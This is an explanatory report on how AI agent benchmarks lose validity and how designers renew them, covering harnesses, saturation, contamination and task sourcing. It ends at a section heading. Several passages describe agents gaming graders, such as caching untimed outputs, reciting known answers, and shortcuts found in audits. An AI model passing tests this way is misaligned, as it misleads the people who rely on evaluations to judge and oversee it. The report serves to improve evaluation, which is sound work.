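# Designing renewed and varied tests of AI agents' capabilities

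## What a test of an AI agent measures and why its scores lose meaning

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act in steps and use tools, for example to open files, run programs or search the web. Developers and outside researchers learn what agents can do mostly by giving them tasks and grading the results. A benchmark is a published set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, and benchmarks now exist for many fields, including software repair, research mathematics, computer security, investment banking and laboratory science. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed results on about forty tests.

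Readers generally take a higher score to mean a more capable agent. A score's validity is how well it supports that claim, and validity can decline even if the test doesn't change. Tasks leak into training data, agents reach the top of the scale, and some agents pass in ways the designers didn't intend. Designers can correct, replace or vary the tasks, but this creates another problem, because a new set of tasks is in effect a new measuring instrument.

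### From instructions to a score

This coding task is invented, but it has the same parts as real benchmarks. The instructions tell the agent that an online shop's program charges for delivery twice when an order holds exactly ten items, and ask for a repair that changes nothing else. The environment is everything the agent can see and change while it works. Here it is an isolated copy of a computer with the shop's 60 code files and twelve existing tests. The harness surrounds the model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), it includes the system prompt (standing instructions that precede any task), the tools the model can call, the way tool output returns to the model, and the trimming of conversations that grow too long. In this example, the harness provides tools for reading and editing files and running commands, and it ends the run after 50 steps.

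The model receives the instructions and requests a search for the word "delivery". The harness runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. The model then opens the file the search found. In it, one rule covers orders of up to ten items and another covers orders of ten or more. The model changes the second rule to "more than ten", runs the twelve tests and submits.

A grader, which can be a program, a written rubric or a person, then scores the agent's work. Here it is a program that copies the edited files into a fresh environment and runs five tests the agent never saw. Two of them failed on the original code and should pass after a correct repair. The other three passed on the original code and must still pass, which catches a repair that breaks something else. The agent gets 1 for the task if all five tests pass and 0 otherwise. An agent that gets 1 on 130 of 200 such tasks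 scores 65%.

A mathematics benchmark can work in much the same way. In the research-level test FrontierMath, a model receives a problem, can run Python code while it thinks, and must submit a short Python function that returns the answer, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none.

The 65% score doesn't show how the agent reached it. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the whole path from task to score needs checking, because a score supports a claim about a capability only if success required that capability. If the agent in the invented task had found the five hidden tests in a stray folder, it could have written code that did nothing but pass them and still have scored 1.

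### Model, harness, budget and task set

An agent's score depends on the model, the harness, the budget and the task set, though league tables often attach it to the model's name alone. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* relays a much larger gap found by Zheng and colleagues, who kept the model and harness fixed but changed the adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. The score was 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one.

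A harness does not appear to raise or lower scores by a fixed amount that analysts could correct for. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, ran four models in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and neither harness consistently helped or hurt. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment-banking work, the choice among three open-source harnesses made only a modest difference to output quality, though it changed running time substantially. The smaller gaps in this literature also call for caution because an agent's results vary even when the same harness runs again unchanged. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?*, researchers had not measured whether changing the harness moves a score by more than this variation.

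A model can get the same score in two runs while solving different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, in a run through its web application and six in Epoch's usual harness, for a total of eight different problems across both runs.

The budget is the amount of time, money or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) that an agent may use on a task. Under FrontierMath's current rules, a model must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000 tokens and is cut off at one million. Epoch raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were reaching the limit more and more often, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Before then, a zero on a problem could mean that the model had no idea how to solve it or that it ran out of tokens partway through.

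Which agent scores highest also depends on the mix of tasks. In *SciWorkBench*, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol led in biology, Claude Code with Opus 5 in chemistry and materials, and Claude Code with Qwen3.8-Max in physics. A benchmark with more physics tasks could have a different winner.

*Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, concludes that comparing two scores from different harnesses means comparing two systems, not two models, and asks leaderboards to require the harness version, environment and dataset version with every submission. This limitation may matter little to a company choosing a product, since organisations deploy coding agents as whole systems, as Jarmak (2026) observes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. It matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether the models themselves are improving.

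### Four ways a score loses meaning

Even a score reported with its harness and budget can lose its meaning over time because of saturation, contamination, faulty tasks, or agents that pass without doing the work.

A test is saturated when it no longer separates the best agents from one another. Frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test from 2020. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thinks this range is so narrow that the differences could be random noise. The scores may be accurate, but they no longer help anyone choose between the models.

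A test is contaminated when an agent gets information about the answers by some means other than the capability being tested, such as having seen the solutions in its training data. OpenAI was concerned that this had happened with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original test but 39.0% on a version OpenAI built with vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. These drops are consistent with earlier exposure having helped the models, but they don't prove it, because the newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit.

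Faulty tasks have wrong answer keys, confusing instructions or broken graders. According to Lee, around 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 93%. Faults can also raise scores when a grader accepts work it should reject.

An agent can pass a test without doing the work if the grader gives credit for something other than the ability it is meant to detect. In a test of how fast a program runs, for example, the agent can save the outputs from an untimed warm-up and return them during the timed run.

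These causes often occur together. Shao and colleagues describe a task from the AutoLab benchmark that called for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The best design, with 60 comparisons, was already public. The agent wrote it out with no sign of a search in its run record, and the grader gave it full marks. The task was contaminated because the answer came from outside, and the grader could not tell recall from discovery. Shao and colleagues also audited 2,385 run records from 15 benchmarks and found evidence of shortcuts in 66.7% of AutoLab's tasks and 67.0% of Frontier Science's runs. They singled out these two benchmarks, so the figures should not be taken as typical of all 15.

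### FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 to September 2026

FrontierMath shows how quickly a hard test can stop being useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released it in November 2024 with original, unpublished problems, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4, with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each spending some weeks on a small piece of research and condensing it into a question whose answer a program can check. Epoch wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

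That report puts the best score at launch at about 5%. A few days later, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, a score equivalent to solving three of the 48 problems that Epoch scores. (The other two are public samples.) GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% and Gemini 3 Pro 19%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48, or 31%. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%.

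In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version with 43 problems, after repairing twelve and removing seven. OpenAI reported scores on this version of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and, in September 2026, 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Two problems were again public, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the other 41. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Its author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Epoch declared the tier saturated, fourteen months after its launch.

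The first and last scores in this history are not directly comparable. The problems changed, the token budget grew tenfold, and the last score comes from OpenAI, which reports the best result at any effort setting. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath. Tier 4 is only partly a private test set, meaning one that its owner withholds from the public and from developers, because OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 original problems and their solutions.

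None of this seems enough to explain the rise. Even if o4-mini had gone from failing to passing all twelve repaired problems, it would have scored 15 of 41, or 37%, leaving aside any effect of the larger token budget. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, at least in that model. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a 29 September 2026 run by Epoch in which a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 100%.

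### Renewal against comparability

Epoch has since moved to harder material. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, so the test again leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. But the 3% cannot go on the same graph as the 97.6%, and the two scores don't show how much harder the new test is.

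An unchanged test becomes less informative over time, but changing it means new scores can no longer be compared with earlier ones. Rerunning old agents on the new version helps, but it costs money and usually covers only some of them. When Epoch raised its token budget in 2025, for example, it reran a selection of recent, high-performing models.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The measure depends on a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. METR hired programmers and timed them to get this baseline. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calls the resulting units interpretable, and in principle a designer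 can add longer tasks while keeping the same scale.

In practice, a test's scale shifts a little with each revision. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased its tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to game or wrongly scored, and switched evaluation software. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and the figures shifted somewhat. Because the tasks and the software changed together, the shift has no single obvious cause. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the old and new results as separate series.

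The enlarged suite was also soon nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In November METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. One of the open-ended tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged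 none of the designs useful.

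## Deciding whether an existing test needs replacing

Replacing a test interrupts the record of past scores, so designers need evidence that the old test has failed. They can check whether it still distinguishes between the leading agents and whether those agents had access to the answers. A test that fails one of these checks may still be worth keeping, depending on why it failed and what people want to conclude from its scores.

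### Measuring saturation

A small gap between the top scores doesn't prove saturation. Two points may be noise on a test of 50 tasks and a real difference on a test of 50,000. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, therefore divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the measurement error of that gap. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, written as fractions, and n is the number of tasks, the calculation is:

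error = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / error

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or more and very high at 0.9 or more.

The usual formula for the error divides by n, but the study divided by √n because its benchmarks ranged from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost always have looked unsaturated. This choice has a large effect. For a hypothetical test of 400 tasks on which the best agent scores 80% and the fifth-best 70%, the index is 0.58, which counts as moderate saturation. With the usual formula it would be about 0.00002, far too low for the test to be called saturated.

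Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, including some agent tests. They found candidates in developers' reports and widely cited papers, and 23 researchers recorded features such as each benchmark's age, size and answer format. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. When the team recalculated the index with the usual formula, the benchmarks' ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation band out of five. The usual formula never gives a higher index than the team's formula, so the study is better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

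The index also can't show whether agents have reached the top of the scale, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. Five agents that all scored about 30% would produce a high index. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and use "saturation" only when the scores are also close to the top of the scale. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides on the study, give the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 as an example of stagnation that ended after a breakthrough in model design. A designer who retires a stagnated test may discard one that the next generation of models would have made useful again.

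Only a few of the design features in the study were associated with lower saturation. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because a larger n shrinks the error used in the index. Tests written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. High saturation was somewhat more common among tests over five years old (54.5%) than among those under two (42.9%), but the trend with age was not statistically significant by itself. Multilingual tests appeared to last longer than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Tests with open-ended answers did no better than multiple-choice tests, and tests built from templates did about as well as the rest. Private tests were as saturated as public ones, but the sample included only four private tests, too few to rule out that secrecy helps.

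Task-by-task results let an analyst compare agents more directly. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, sort agents into tiers by going down the ranking and starting a new tier whenever an agent is significantly worse than the leader of the current one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug repairs from real software projects, the top ten agents in September 2024 spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed one tier. No agent was close to 100%, so this may be what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

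Grading errors on SWE-bench Verified were also larger than the differences between agents. A stricter set of tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted repairs, while neighbouring agents' scores typically differed by 0.2 to 0.4 points. When Dong and colleagues corrected the results, the leading tier among the top 30 shrank from 23 agents to five. This still didn't separate any neighbouring pair, but it identified a leading group without any new tasks. Harder tasks with equally weak graders would have had the same problem.

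### Five kinds of contamination

A contaminated test can still separate agents clearly, since the gaps between their scores may reflect which models have been exposed to the answers. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides contamination into five types by how the answer information reaches the model. The first is direct contamination, and each later type is not stopped by at least the main remedy for the type before it.

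| Type | Source of the answer information | Example | Remedy it defeats | Remedy that can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The task itself, in the training data | A public benchmark's questions and answers end up in training data | None | Withholding the task |
| Derivative | The document behind the task | A private genetics test uses published case reports that the model has read | Withholding the task | Tracking sources, or requiring the model to combine several |
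| Temporal | An outcome that became known before training ended | A model must predict a disease gene from older evidence, but has read about the discovery | Tracking sources, because they predate the discovery | Using outcomes still unknown when training ended |
| Distributional | Many similar tasks in the training data | A model solves a new word problem but fails when the names or numbers change | Writing new tasks after training ended | Changing details that shouldn't affect the answer |
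| Acquired | Something the agent finds during the run | A coding agent finds the correct repair in the project's version history | Every control on training data, including new tasks | Isolating the agent and reading its run record |

Angulo and colleagues call contamination direct if withholding the task would have prevented the exposure, and derivative if it would not. A reworded or translated copy of a question therefore counts as direct, even though a search for matching text may miss it. They cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model (13 billion parameters) to the level of GPT-4.

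Distributional contamination is harder to separate from ability, because people also learn from similar examples. It matters when the test is supposed to measure reasoning and the model relies on a familiar pattern instead. Angulo and colleagues ask evaluators to choose a set of harmless changes before scoring and to report results on both the original and the changed tasks. Acquired contamination depends on what a given agent could reach during a given run, so a benchmark's designers can't rule it out in advance for every user.

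Forecasting questions are especially open to temporal contamination because the event may have happened by the time training ended. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared how models ranked on 208 forecasting questions and on 94 questions that the researchers considered clean. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.53. Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth, and LLaMA 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from fourteenth to sixth. Contamination may not explain all of this movement, since 46 of the 94 clean questions were new and rankings based on fewer questions are noisier.

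Published reports seldom contain enough information to check for all five types of contamination. Angulo and colleagues had two people from outside their team read 41 documents, a mix of developers' system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. For the first capability score in each document, the readers recorded whether each contamination control was fully described, mentioned or omitted. None of the 38 documents kept for the final analysis covered all five types. Only 5% fully described a control for direct contamination, 8% for temporal, 8% for distributional and none for derivative. Of the 21 evaluations in which the system could have reached outside information, one fully described a control for acquired contamination.

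These percentages are rough because the two readers often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items they recorded. The zeros, for derivative and distributional contamination, overstate the disagreement. The readers gave the same answer for 79% of documents, but it was almost always that the information was absent, and kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. For acquired contamination they agreed on only 55%, and most of the disagreements left after the team clarified its instructions were about whether the category applied. The low rate of full disclosure is probably real, but the audit isn't reliable enough to rank the five types by how often reports cover them.

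An evaluator may not know whether a model's training data contained a task, because developers seldom publish that data. Angulo and colleagues' disclosure form therefore allows "unknown" as an answer. In such cases, the scores may give some evidence.

### Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. If part of a model's score comes from memory, the model should do better on tasks from before the cutoff than on equally difficult tasks from after it. But the two sets are seldom equally difficult, so the comparison also needs an agent that couldn't have seen either set.

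In this invented example, a new agent attempts 50 tasks from before its training cutoff and 50 from after it. An older agent, whose cutoff comes before both sets, attempts the same 100 tasks.

| Invented results | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent | 39/50 (78%) | 28/50 (56%) | 22 points |
| Older agent | 20/50 (40%) | 15/50 (30%) | 10 points |

The new agent's 22-point drop has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 40 points, but the drop alone isn't clear evidence of contamination. The older agent also dropped 10 points, and memory of the tasks can't explain that. If the later tasks were harder by the same amount for both agents, 12 points of the new agent's drop remain to be explained.

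Those 12 points have a wide margin of error because they depend on four scores, each from only 50 tasks. The variance of a score p on 50 tasks is p(1 − p)/50. Adding the four variances and taking the square root gives a standard error of 13.2 points, and a 95% interval of about −14 to 38. The results are compatible with anything from no contamination to a great deal of it. If the percentages stayed the same, each set would need about 230 tasks for the interval to exclude zero. Because both agents attempted the same tasks, comparing their results task by task could narrow the interval.

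The older agent's drop in score may not show how much harder the later tasks are for the new agent, and adding tasks wouldn't settle this. A change that lowers a weak agent's score by 10 points might lower a strong agent's by 3 or 20, for example if the later set has more medium-length tasks that only the strong agent can finish. An older agent close in ability to the new one makes a better comparison, as do several older agents whose scores fall by similar amounts.

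Published comparisons of this kind have given mixed results. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested an agent running Gemini 3 Pro on crashes in the kernel, the central program of an operating system. The agent resolved crashes at a 6.85% higher rate when developers had fixed the bug before the model's January 2025 cutoff, and it produced repairs almost identical to the developers' own at a 22.73% higher rate. The larger increase in near-copies would be expected if the model remembered some of the fixes, but the earlier bugs may also have had more obvious fixes. The researchers compared the two groups of bugs by patch size and kernel subsystem, both of which could affect difficulty.

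*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover scientific findings, shows why comparisons of tasks from before and after a model's cutoff should account for difficulty. An agent running o4-mini scored 64.6 on easy tasks from before the cutoff and 42.1 on easy tasks from after it, but on hard tasks it scored 12.2 on the earlier ones and 20.1 on the later ones. These groups shared only 40 tasks, and the paper reports no consistent advantage for earlier tasks once tasks are separated by difficulty.

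In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, models generally scored higher on questions whose sources appeared after their training cutoff. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.5% on later questions and 59.6% on earlier ones. The researchers took this as a sign that contamination was unlikely, but the later questions may have been easier, which could have hidden any benefit from memorizing earlier sources. GPT-5.4's comparison also included only three later questions. Tests of the newest models will often have too few later questions, because little new material has appeared since their training ended.

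The way designers make questions may also affect whether scores drop after a model's cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) followed scores on synthesised mathematics and physics questions over 26 months and found no consistent fall after the models' cutoffs. Seeing the sources may not have helped the models, or turning the sources into new questions may have removed what the models could remember. A flat result is therefore weak evidence that a test made from the same sources by another method is uncontaminated.

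These comparisons also depend on correct dates. *BioStudyBench* (2026) dates each biomedical paper by its first appearance anywhere, including as a preprint (a version posted before journal publication), and this rule excluded 95 candidate papers. Using journal publication dates would have placed those papers after the cutoff, even though models could already have read them. Developers usually supply the cutoff, and outsiders can't check it.

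### Replacing, rescoring or reusing a test

If contamination explains much of a score, the designer has to remove or replace the affected tasks, because finer scoring would only measure the leaked answers more precisely. Broken graders need repair before anyone can judge whether the tasks are too easy. When a test is clean, correctly graded and saturated, the designer can choose whether to replace it. Replacing it would make comparisons over time even scarcer. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports on leading models from seven developers and found that only a third of the agent results in a typical report could be compared with results for the developer's previous leading model.

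Dong and colleagues propose changing a test's scoring before replacing the test. Under pass/fail scoring, an agent that barely meets the standard gets the same score as one that far exceeds it. ALE-Bench, for example, consists of 40 programming contests with numerical scores. When Dong and colleagues counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten formed a single tier. This scoring ignored how far a run exceeded the median, which nearly half of all runs in the data had beaten. When the scores gave credit for that margin, the same runs separated the top ten into three tiers, or at least two allowing for the small number of contests.

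Their scoring rule needs a baseline result, a strong reference result and a measurable quantity J, such as running time. An agent first has to pass a check that its work is valid. Its score is then:

score = log(J / J_baseline) / log(J_reference / J_baseline)

Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 3 count as 3. Suppose a program takes 80 seconds and an expert has reduced this to 20. An agent that gets it down to 40 seconds scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that reaches 10 seconds scores 1.5. Pass/fail scoring against the expert would give 0, 1 and 1. The logarithm gives equal credit for each halving of the time, and the limit of 3 keeps one very high result from dominating the average. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks would have contributed 79% of the total under a plain linear score, compared with 11% under the logarithmic one.

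Dong and colleagues also tried raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level. This separated the newer top ten into two tiers, but 89% of the models released before 2026 then scored zero on every contest. A single pass mark distinguishes only between agents near that level, while graded credit can cover a wider range.

Graded scoring only works for tasks whose results vary by degree, and many tasks have only a right and a wrong result. Among the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line, 18 had graders that measured a quantity and then discarded it. Dong and colleagues found no such graders in samples of 20 to 30 tasks from each of three other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. They reran 13 of the Terminal-Bench tasks with four models and recorded the quantity. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied under pass/fail scoring. On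 one task, which these three models passed in every run, Opus 5 achieved a median speedup of 10.9 times and the other two 1.3 times. Across all 13 tasks, though, graded scoring separated only one of the tied pairs, by a narrow statistical margin and with only three attempts per task. The rerun shows that pass/fail scores can hide large differences on single tasks, but it doesn't show that graded scoring would produce a reliable new ranking.

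On other benchmarks, giving credit for performance beyond the reference added little or made the ranking less clear. Only 3.7% of runs in METR's data beat the reference, so there was little extra performance to reward. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scoring divided the top ten into four tiers, while the graded score divided them into three. The method works best when agents regularly exceed the pass mark and the margin is meaningful.

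Researchers can also use a saturated test to learn things other than which agent scores highest. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can reproduce scientific papers' results from their published code and data. At its release, the best agent reached 60% on the easiest version. After agents neared the ceiling on the hardest version, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues examined the agents' run records in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) and found that 15 of its 45 tasks had errors and 20 allowed shortcuts. These faults had been hard to see earlier because weaker agents seldom got far enough to encounter them.

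The team repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added new ones, producing a 39-task version. This version was still saturated, with the best agent scoring 100% and several others 97.4%. But it still produced results that a company choosing an agent could use. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run. The harness also mattered. GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex harness but 51.3% in the CORE-Agent harness, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%. The team also ran five agents repeatedly. They passed 93% of the time on average, but their average confidence in their own answers was only 32.1%.

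Nadgir and colleagues then tested whether an agent helps people do this work. Five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in 50 sessions, half with an agent and half without. Working without one took 2.11 times as long. That figure may be too low, because five of the 25 unaided sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. But the participants co-wrote the study and knew when they had an agent's help. The study measured time and did not check whether the reproductions were correct. It also used a new set of papers, so it supports asking a different question after saturation more than keeping the old tasks.

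Neither paper removes the need for harder tasks. Dong and colleagues raised the pass mark on existing tasks but did not test the effect of adding different ones in a new version. Cost and reliability matter to buyers, but measuring them doesn't show whether a new model can do something no earlier model could. Nadgir and colleagues did test 12 agents on 19 tasks from mostly different fields, including physics and engineering, and the top five agents were again statistically tied. With so few tasks, even an agent that passed all of them had a confidence interval reaching down to 83%.

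The strongest reason to write new tasks is that the old ones leave out part of the work people care about. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises CORE-Bench for drawing on an archive of projects that were already likely to reproduce. In some fields, more than half of published computational results fail to reproduce even when the original code and data are available. A near-perfect CORE-Bench score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can recognise a result that doesn't reproduce. Finer scoring or cheaper runs on the same tasks wouldn't fix this.

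## Finding and writing new tasks

Designers can collect new tasks from recent real-world work, pay experts to write them, have agents compete against one another, or have AI systems write them. The table compares these sources in general terms, and a given test may do better or worse than the table suggests.

| Source | Freshness | Cost | Realism | Reliability of grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent real-world material | High at first, but lost as newer models train on later data | Low per task once the collection software works | High for the kind of work collected | Good if the work came with tests or a known outcome |
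| Experts | High if they avoid published material | High | Depends on what the designer asks for | Good after independent review |
| Contests between agents | Every game is different | No tasks to write, but many games to run | Low for work that people do alone | Clear winner, but no fixed standard |
| AI systems | New questions, often from familiar sources | Low to write, higher to check | Uncertain | Weak until someone checks the answers |

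### Collecting recent real-world material

LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, has one of the simplest collection pipelines. The team takes problems from three programming-contest websites (LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces) and records when each appeared, so evaluators can limit a test to problems published after a model's training cutoff. Because each answer is a single program, there is almost no environment to build. The team uses the contest site's own tests where it can get them, and otherwise generates inputs and runs correct solutions on them to find the expected outputs. The collection grew from 400 problems in its first release to 1,055 in its sixth, which runs to April 2025.

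LiveBench, by White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), uses a wider range of material, including mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. Every question has an answer that a program can check. The team planned monthly updates that would replace the whole set about every six months, and delays publishing the newest questions. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both began by testing models on single questions, but LiveBench added coding tasks for agents in 2025.

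Tasks for coding agents take more preparation, because each one needs an old copy of a software project that still runs. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, automated this work for a benchmark called SWE-bench-Live:

1. The pipeline searches GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for problem reports from 2024 or later that developers resolved with a code change and new tests.
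2. An AI agent reads the project's installation files and tries commands in an isolated environment until the project's tests run. It can install only software versions that existed at the time, since newer ones might break the project.
3. The pipeline runs the tests before and after the developers' own repair. It keeps a task only if at least one test changes from failing to passing and repeated runs agree.

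The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, and the team planned to add more every month.

SWE-rebench, by Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) at the cloud company Nebius, applies a similar method on a larger scale. One language model writes installation instructions for each project and revises them when they fail. Another rates how clear the problem report is, how hard the task is and how fair its tests are. The pipeline produced just over 21,000 tasks from about 450,000 proposed code changes, and the team released them mainly for training agents. SWE-rebench's public ranking uses a smaller set of recent tasks. The team runs every model five times on these tasks in the same harness, and marks a result as possibly contaminated if the model came out after the tasks.

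Tasks with known publication dates have revealed probable contamination. Jain and colleagues found that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, around the time the models were finished. Their scores on problems from the other sites were much steadier. This suggests that the training data included LeetCode problems, since a general rise in difficulty would have lowered the other scores too.

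The results from SWE-bench-Live are harder to interpret. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live in the same harness. Unfamiliar projects explain little of this gap, because the agent solved about 23% of the new tasks from the 12 projects that SWE-bench Verified covers, compared with about 19% of the rest. The remaining gap may come from contamination, or from human reviewers having removed unclear and unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified but not from SWE-bench-Live.

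A recent task may still be of a familiar kind. Contest organisers reuse standard techniques, and a bug reported last week may resemble thousands of earlier ones, so distributional contamination remains possible. Difficulty can also change from month to month. A pipeline that adds new projects may bring in larger or messier code, and a contest site may publish more beginners' problems in one month than in the next.

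Recent tasks also soon become old enough that they could be in a new model's training data. Suppose a live benchmark adds 50 tasks a month, and a developer releases a model three months after its training cutoff. Only 150 tasks are certain to be new to the model, however large the collection is. Evaluators could wait for more new tasks, but users want the results when the model comes out.

Designers can also turn recent research into much longer tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which asks agents to find a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The first version used a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the source paper's performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.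 The source paper's result gives agents a measurable target, and they are free to reach it with a different technique. But this version covers only one technique, so the 15% may reflect that choice as much as the agents' research ability. Every new version will also need another suitable paper.

### Real work that a program can grade

Even pipelines that start from real work collect an unusual part of it. SWE-rebench kept about 5% of the code changes it started with, and each had to come with usable tests. The benchmark leaves out work that nobody wrote a test for or that ended in a disagreement about what to build. Lee notes that real workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that their goals may change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

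Automatic grading also affects tasks that designers write from scratch. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's acknowledgment in its own paper that automatic grading restricts the format of solutions and tends to make tasks less open-ended. Citing this and other differences from real work, he argues that METR's time horizons provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. His objection goes too far against the narrow claim that agents are improving at well-specified programming, but it is much stronger when someone uses the same scores to predict what agents can do in a job.

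In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Time horizons estimated from a general capability index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might work up to ten times faster. Even a full tenfold correction would leave a gap of three to four times. The comparison is rough, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure himself and the longer horizons are projected from the index rather than measured directly.

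A designer can include some tasks that need human graders. These cost more and give less consistent scores, but without them the test covers only the part of the job that a program can check.

### Commissioning tasks from experts

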